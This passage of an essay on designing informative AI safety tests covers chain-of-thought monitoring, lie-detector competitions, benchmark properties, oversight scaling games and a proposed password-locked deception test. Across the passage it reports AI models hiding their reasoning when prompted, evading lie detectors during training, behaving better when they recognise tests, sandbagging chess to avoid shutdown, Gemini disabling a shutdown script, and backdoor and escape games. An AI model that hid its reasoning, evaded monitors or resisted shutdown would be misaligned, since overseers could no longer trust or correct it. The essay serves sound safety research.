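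Some clues were so hard that the models could almost never decode them this way. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three where a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked out the answer. Another AI model, which saw the problem and the chain of thought but not the clue, detected the use of a clue 99.3 percent of the time across all difficulties. It correctly reported no clue use in 96.2 percent of the runs that had no clue. It detected 99 percent on average even when the clues needed no reasoning, although the models often failed to mention those clues.

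These figures should be discounted too. METR counts a chain of thought as faithful if it shows every major step, even if it never admits to using a clue, which is a looser standard than Anthropic's. The model couldn't solve the problems in the runs with a clue but could solve those in the runs without one, so the detector may partly have been checking whether the written maths led to the answer. METR's prompts also told the models to use the clues. Professional prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make models hide their reasoning, and succeeded to some extent with easy clues but not with hard ones. Nobody trained a model to hide its reasoning, which might work better than prompting. METR also expects that chains of thought won't reveal simple misbehaviour, such as letting an applicant's race affect the review of a CV.

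Other work supports both sides. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that a clue can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the model never mentions it, so leaving out a clue does not prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. An example from Goodfire, an interpretability company, shows how little an easy question can reveal. A probe could read a model's answer to a history question before the prompt had finished, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, 2025), however, found contradictions without planting any clues. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes argued for "yes" both times.

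The claim that models sometimes leave out what drives their answers has held up, although some of the original evidence for it was faulty. But the evidence has not supported the broader conclusion that reading their reasoning is useless for monitoring. That conclusion was about harder tasks, and the easy clues were poor evidence for it. A model doesn't need to write down a step it can do at once, so the easiest clues left the least reasoning to read. It would have helped to run the test without the clue, to see how often the "failure" appears anyway, and to check whether the task was hard enough that the model had to write out its reasoning.

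### In defence of toy problems

Casper argues against relying on toy problems in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. In 2023 Casper set two puzzles for researchers who study how networks compute their answers. One was to find the rule behind the labels a small network had learned to give handwritten digits, and the other was to do the same for a network that sorted pairs of numbers into two groups. Two researchers solved both sooner than Casper had expected, but Casper still called the puzzles "completely toy" and wrote that future ones should not be, because researchers may choose tasks that happen to suit their tools. For the digit puzzle, a hint Casper had published also allowed one person to find the rule just by playing with the network, without any interpretability.

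Defenders of toy problems argue that a toy problem can isolate one difficulty, so researchers can make progress on it without solving several others at once. Toy experiments are also cheap to repeat, and students and small groups can run them without a large computing budget. New ideas tend to perform badly at first, and few people would pay for a large trial of something that doesn't work yet. Defenders don't want to use toy problems exclusively. Researchers can later test the ideas on larger models and drop the ones that fail.

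The number puzzle supports the defenders. The people who solved it never recovered the original rule, but they made a strong case that studying the network could not reveal it, because the network had learned to label each point from its neighbours, without any neat algorithm. In a large model, it would have been much harder to tell whether the rule was missing or the tools were too weak to find it.

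A toy test can save a lot of money even if passing it barely raises confidence in a method. Suppose that 5 of 100 new methods would work at scale, that a toy test costs 1 unit per method, and that a full trial costs 100. All five good methods pass the toy test, but so do 45 of the others, so a pass raises a method's chance of working only from 5 to 10 percent. Running full trials of all 100 methods costs 10,000 units. Running the toy test on all 100 and then full trials of the 50 that pass costs 5,100 units and finds the same five methods.

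*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that it is reasonable to doubt a particular theory while it is new and untested, but that doubting theories in general is a poor long-term bet. It also urges researchers to study problems that matter instead of only toy ones. An uninformative success should leave confidence in a method where it started, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence against the method. For example, a developer who took the results with easy clues as proof that chains of thought are useless might have stopped reading them, and so lost a monitor that caught nearly every case in METR's tests.

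## What would make a safety test informative about larger systems?

Passing a test should raise confidence that a method will work on larger systems only if most methods that would fail there also fail the test. Seven properties make this more likely, and a test can have all of them without using a large model. A tester can get even stronger evidence by predicting a method's result on a larger model and then checking the prediction.

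### Headroom above a tuned baseline

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector. According to EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, written by one of the teams, the organisers supplied two validation sets, Iris and Notus, and a simple baseline in which a small language model reads a transcript and judges whether it contains a lie. The table gives the average AUROC over three models.

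| Validation set | Plain baseline | EleutherAI's black-box detector |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.961 | 0.966 |
| Notus | 0.556 | 0.885 |

On Iris, a month of work produced a gain of 0.005. A reader who saw only that result would conclude that the detector added nothing, even though it added a great deal on Notus.

A tester can check whether a test leaves room for improvement by first running simple baselines, with as much tuning as the new method will get. If the best baseline already scores within a few hundredths of the highest possible score, the test needs harder items.

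But an item is most informative about ability when about half of the test-takers pass it, so the items shouldn't be as hard as possible. Ndzomga looked for small sets of tasks that rank AI agents in the same order as a full benchmark. For this reason, one of the selection rules kept only tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents had solved. The rule was tried on eight benchmarks, and on those where it worked, it removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks. The table compares it with other rules that kept the same number of tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents were ranked in exactly the same order as on the full benchmark.

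| Tasks kept | Rank correlation with the full benchmark |
|---|---|
| Solved by 30 to 70 percent of agents | 0.910 |
| Easiest | 0.894 |
| Spread evenly over difficulty levels | 0.875 |
| Chosen to fit earlier agents' scores | 0.842 |
| Random | 0.816 |
| Hardest | 0.638 |

The easiest tasks do surprisingly well, mostly because these benchmarks contain so many hard tasks that the easiest ones are of medium difficulty. On a programming benchmark where the easiest and medium-difficulty selections overlapped by only 14 percent, the medium-difficulty tasks reached 0.938 and the easiest 0.861. Selecting medium-difficulty tasks doesn't suit every benchmark, since one had only four tasks in that range, which was too few.

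### No leaked answers

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write benchmarks for other AI agents. In one benchmark, the solver had to work out from tables and figures whether a paper's authors had really answered their reviewers. But the agent had left notes in those files, including one stating outright that a table lacked the comparisons a reviewer had requested. The agent had predicted in its design document that baselines would score below 0.6, but they scored close to the maximum. The AI model behind the agent found the notes when it was separately given the job of reviewing the finished benchmark.

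Li and colleagues point out that a broken task, an impossible requirement or a faulty grader can also produce a low score, so a low score doesn't prove that a test is good. They therefore required the agent's own reference solution to score at least 0.9 before any solver tried the tasks. This shows that a solution exists and gives a rough ceiling for scores.

A tester can check for leaks by removing the part of the input that should be necessary and seeing whether a simple classifier still succeeds. For white-box methods, the tester also has to question the model directly, because its answers may already reveal what the method is supposed to find. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. When given simple prompts, Qwen3-235B identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, so their attempts to improve on this by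 training were inconclusive. They did their main experiments on Gemma 3 models, where prompting scored between 0.46 and 0.80.

### A distraction more prominent than the target

A detector that responds to whatever differs most between two groups of texts will pass any test in which the target is the biggest difference. In ordinary conversations, topic and tone probably vary much more than honesty does. As we saw earlier, a professor's opinion made several methods worse at identifying the truth.

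In the competition, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on many kinds of deception. Each probe had a statistically significant inversion on at least one new dataset, ranking honest replies as more suspicious than lies. A probe that had picked up a real signal of lying might weaken on new data, but it should not reverse.

The tester can deliberately add a distraction, for example by making half of the lies and half of the honest replies answers to angry users. The tester should first confirm that anger is the more prominent feature, for instance by checking that principal component analysis separates angry from calm conversations before it separates lies from honest replies. The detector is then tested on distinguishing lies to calm users from honest replies to angry ones, and lies to angry users from honest replies to calm ones. If it responds to anger, it will do well on one comparison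 and score below 0.5 on the other.

### Realistic rarity

Most test sets are about half bad cases, while in real use nearly every case is harmless. If a share $\pi$ of replies are lies, and a detector catches a share $t$ of the lies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the honest replies, then the share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

If one reply in 10,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 90 percent of lies but flags 1 percent of honest replies, fewer than one in 100 of its alarms will be correct.

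The tester can measure $t$ and $f$ on separate collections and put any value of $\pi$ into the formula, so the test set doesn't need 10,000 honest replies for every lie. But showing that $f$ is small still takes many honest replies. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ honest replies, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that $f$ is below about $3/n$, so showing that $f$ is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 replies with no false alarms. These replies should come from ordinary use, and the developers should fix the alarm threshold beforehand, when they have few or no bad examples to guide them.

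The competition shows why the threshold matters. On Iris, the plain baseline had an AUROC of 0.961 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.821.

### Several constructions of the same flaw

Hopkins and colleagues built 12 settings in which models lie, including pressure to protect an employer's image and a chess program that plays badly to avoid being shut down. They trained a detector on half the kinds of lie and tested it on the other half. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds it had trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely above simple prompting. A tester with only one setting would have seen the 0.95 and missed the weaker result on other kinds of lie.

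Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not fix this. A detector trained on one form of feigned inability also caught deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies did not carry over to role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie did.

So the datasets have to differ in any feature a shortcut could use. Five datasets written by the same AI may be little more informative than one. A simple check is to train a word-count classifier on one dataset and test it on another. If it still works, the two share surface clues, and a detector could be using those clues too.

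Researchers also need to check that each construction contains the intended flaw. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels, about a quarter of the labels changed. Many model organisms start from Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of this model yes-or-no questions about hidden goals, and it falsely confessed to flaws on 17 to 27 percent of the questions. A confession from a model organism built on it is therefore weak evidence that the flaw was successfully planted.

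### Adjustable difficulty

An average score can hide large differences between difficulty levels. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of a model, each on maths problems of a single difficulty level, and tested every copy on all five levels. The copies' average scores were nearly identical, but those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones, while those trained on hard problems did well on both. The researchers recommend reporting results for each difficulty level separately.

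A test with adjustable difficulty also stays useful longer. Ndzomga warns that a large jump in agents' abilities can quickly make a selection of medium-difficulty tasks obsolete, since tasks that half of today's agents fail may be trivial for next year's. If testers can raise the difficulty, as in *Pando*, where a hidden rule can involve one fact or several, they can keep the test challenging as agents improve. Plotting the results against difficulty then shows where a method starts to fail.

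The adjustment has to make the same task harder without making it impossible. An AI agent rewarded only for low scores can write tasks nobody can solve, which is another reason for the reference solution. When Li and colleagues let the agent choose its own benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on it. On the benchmark about replies to reviewers, Opus scored 83.1 when a person gave the agent one sentence of direction, and 65.9 when the agent received detailed instructions and selected sources. These are single runs, so the exact differences may not repeat.

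### A held-out setting fixed in advance

Teams in the competition could submit a new detector every 30 minutes, and EleutherAI's two researchers evaluated about 290 detector modules over the month. By the end, detectors whose leaderboard scores differed by a few thousandths could behave very differently on unfamiliar lies. The organisers used a hidden test set to decide the final ranking, so late gains on the leaderboard did not guarantee a better final place. EleutherAI responded by building its own collection of 28 kinds of test data.

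Keeping the questions secret isn't enough if they closely resemble the training questions. Chen and colleagues measured this by training one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another directly on its test questions. If the two copies score $s_{\text{train}}$ and $s_{\text{test}}$ on the test questions, the oracle performance gap is

$$\frac{s_{\text{test}}-s_{\text{train}}}{s_{\text{test}}}.$$

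For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, the gap was between −0.05 and 0.66 percent on four benchmarks. Training on the exact test questions gave the model almost no advantage, so a good score on these benchmarks is little evidence that a model can handle anything new. But the gap depends on the training method as well as the benchmark. When the researchers trained the model to imitate worked solutions instead, the gap on one of the maths benchmarks was 35 percent.

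A held-out setting should therefore differ in kind from the development data, and the scoring rules need to be fixed early. For their audit of existing benchmarks in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) wrote their scoring definitions first, tried them on two benchmarks, and tightened two definitions that were unclear. People from outside the team then scored the remaining benchmarks, so nobody could adjust a definition to suit the result.

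### Predicting the result on a larger model

A test with all seven properties still measures a method only on the models tested. The tester can get evidence about scale by running the method on models of several sizes, publishing a prediction for a larger model, and then testing the method on that model.

Suppose a detector's lead over the best baseline is known for five models, each twice as large as the one before. The tester fits a straight line to the lead against the number of doublings. If $n$ results at positions $x_i$, with average $\bar x$, scatter around the line with standard deviation $\sigma$, a prediction for position $x^*$ has a standard error of

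$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(x^*-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}}.$$

With $\sigma$ estimated at 0.02, the 95 percent interval is about ±0.09 for a model one doubling beyond the largest one measured and ±0.16 for a model five doublings beyond it. A lead of 0.10 today would therefore support a useful prediction one doubling ahead but not five, even if the relationship is a straight line.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the ability to supervise a model changes with capability. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent:

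- In debate, a judge has to pick the side that is right.
- In the code game, a reviewer has to spot a backdoor that the opponent has planted in a program.
- In the party game Mafia, villagers have to identify the killer among them.
- In a war game, a monitor has to stop a simulated AI from escaping.

Every model received a rating in each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

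$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's Chatbot Arena score, used as a measure of general ability. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, capability helped the opponent more than the reviewer.

They used the fitted lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points more capable than the first overseer. The calculation allows intermediate steps, in which each model that passes inspection helps to oversee a stronger one. The success rate was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for the code game and 9.4 for the war game. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so debate's much higher rate is less than two percentage points better than guessing.

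Small errors in the fitted lines matter a lot at this distance. If the difference between the two slopes is wrong by 0.2, extending the lines by 400 points shifts the ratings by 80 points relative to each other. In a contest predicted to be even, each side's chance of winning could then be anywhere between 39 and 61 percent.

### When the trend breaks

Engels and colleagues assume that skill at any game levels off among both the weakest and the strongest models. They checked this on a toy game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever says "21" wins. Performance was flat among the weakest models, rose steadily among stronger ones, and stopped rising once models found the perfect strategy. A line fitted only to the weakest models would have predicted no progress, and one fitted only to the middle would have predicted endless progress. The forecasts for a 400-point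 gap assume that performance does not reach such a ceiling.

A trend can also change when its cause reaches a limit. In the code game, more capable opponents won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no better hidden than those of weaker opponents. Once nearly all backdoors work, win rates can't rise much further for this reason, so the earlier trend is no guide to how often even more capable opponents will win.

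New abilities are the most worrying case, since they can change what a test measures. When Anthropic ran its standard alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero. Anyone following the trend would have seen a model that had become safe. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and when the researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. (The suppression may have caused some of this misbehaviour, but it is unlikely to explain a score of exactly zero.)

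Work from 2026 suggests that trends are specific to the task. Cooney and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between a model's capability and how well four detectors caught its prompted lies, but this trend did not predict how well they caught lies that models had learned in training. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used a second model to flag a model's wrong answers. Detection was better when the capability gap between the two models was larger on trivia questions (a correlation of 0.63), but there was no significant trend on exam-style questions or school maths. Size can also be a poor measure of progress. In the tests by Hopkins and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B lied in 41.7 percent of cases and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 25.6 percent.

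All these trends describe models the researchers had already measured. To test one, someone has to publish a forecast before measuring new models, with an interval narrow enough that the results could fall outside it.

### The argument over proxy tasks

Nobody can study the systems that matter most, so in December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, recommended choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. Success on a good proxy task would make you believe you had made progress towards that goal. The team mainly argued from its own work on sparse autoencoders, where it learned more from definite tasks than from months of trying to reconstruct activations more accurately.

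The team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, Gemini complied every time, so they didn't need a white-box method. The team thinks toy models and deliberately flawed ones can still be worth studying, but they need a more convincing link to the real goal because their quirks may not carry over.

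Critics object to letting a metric direct research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers can't pursue both understanding and a better score, because improving the score displaces understanding. Its example is tools that describe activations in words, where a tester can't trace which part of an activation led to a description and the thoughts the tool reports may be fabricated. Others point out that many great discoveries came from curiosity, and that nobody could have named a suitable proxy task for them beforehand. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position. It accepts that research needs to be grounded in real behaviour and data, but finds something missing on both sides.

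The more practical objection, which DeepMind's team acknowledges, is that a proxy drifts away from the goal once people optimise it. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss every lie told without such a statement. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) used a lie detector to help label the data for further training. In some runs, the model learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85 percent of the time. But when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or a penalty kept the model close enough to its original state, training could make the model honest. Optimising a proxy therefore doesn't always ruin it, and the quality of the proxy makes a large difference.

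The team advises researchers to keep attacking their own proxies but doesn't explain how anyone would notice the drift. The most workable answer is probably to keep a second measure that nobody optimises and to stop when the two diverge. The audits in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures worked this way.

### A small test of a deception detector

As an example of a test that could meet the whole list, suppose a new detector reads a chatbot's activations and is meant to flag replies in which the chatbot falsely denies knowing something.

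The testers fine-tune a model on a secret, such as the name of an invented company's next product, and train it to deny knowing the secret unless the user gives a password. They train a twin in the same way on a different secret, then ask both models about both secrets. A denial is a lie if the model was trained on that secret and honest if it wasn't, even when the wording is identical. When given the password, the model that knows the secret answers truthfully.

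Each pair of models produces 200 lies, 100 honest denials and 100 truthful answers. A rule that flags every denial can't separate the lies from the honest denials, but it separates them perfectly from the truthful answers, so its AUROC is the average of 0.5 and 1, or 0.75. A detector that only detects whether a model knows the secret also scores 0.75. A perfect lie detector would score 1, which is 0.25 higher than either shortcut.

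The testers plant secrets in eight ways. The developers are allowed to use three of them: fine-tuning on demonstrations, on documents, or on preference pairs, all written by AI. A separate team builds the other five. Three of these are the same methods with text written by people, the fourth is distillation from another model, and the fifth mixes secrets into ordinary training data.

| Property | What the testers do | Condition |
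|---|---|---|
| Headroom | Tune word counts, a strong model that reads the transcript, and the question "Did you lie?" | Best baseline no higher than 0.80; otherwise rebuild the test |
| No leaks | Question the models further about their identical denials | AUROC no higher than 0.60 from the answers; otherwise rebuild the test |
| Prominent distraction | Make half of the users in every group angry | Detector at least 0.80 on lies to calm users against honest replies to angry ones, and on the reverse |
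| Rarity | Add 10,000 ordinary honest replies | At most 4 false alarms, with at least half of the lies caught |
| Several constructions | Score each of the five held-out constructions separately | Detector at least 0.05 above the best baseline on all five |
| Adjustable difficulty | Put zero to three steps of inference between question and secret, with 50 lies per level | Detector ahead of the baseline at every level |
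| Held-out setting | Have the developers publish the detector, threshold and predictions before the held-out models exist | No changes afterwards |
| Scale | Measure the lead at five sizes and predict it for a sixth, twice as large | Result inside the predicted interval, and the whole interval above zero |

With 200 lies and 200 honest replies, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02. A detector no better than the baseline would still beat it on all five held-out constructions about 3 percent of the time. The detector's average lead over the baseline across the five has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the prediction for the sixth size could be accurate to about ±0.04 if sampling is the only source of variation. Four false alarms in 10,000 replies would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the true false alarm rate is below 0.1 percent. But if one reply in 10,000 were a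 lie, a detector that caught half the lies with a 0.1 percent false alarm rate would be right in only about one alarm in 21.

At harder levels, the testers count a denial as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly when it has the password. Otherwise, the model may not have worked out the answer. The whole test needs 16 fine-tuned models at each size, or 96 in total, fewer than the 157 in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

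A detector could pass this test by detecting that the model knows the secret and is denying it, without detecting any intention to deceive. Changing what the user appears to know would help distinguish these possibilities, but Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence, so no test can use a verified set of lies. The test also covers only flat denials. EleutherAI expects deception in long tasks to come partly from omissions and slanted reports that contain no clearly false statement, and the detector might miss all of those.

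The design puts no pressure on the model to fool the detector. If a company later used the detector's verdicts in training, the model could learn to evade it, and the published results would then no longer apply. Users, tools and instructions can also change the result. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave several models the same prompt, asking them to help users check their answers. The prompt raised one model to the top score and had no measurable effect on another. The sixth model is also only twice as large as the fifth, so the prediction can't cover a system with some new ability, such as recognising that the questions about the invented company are a test.
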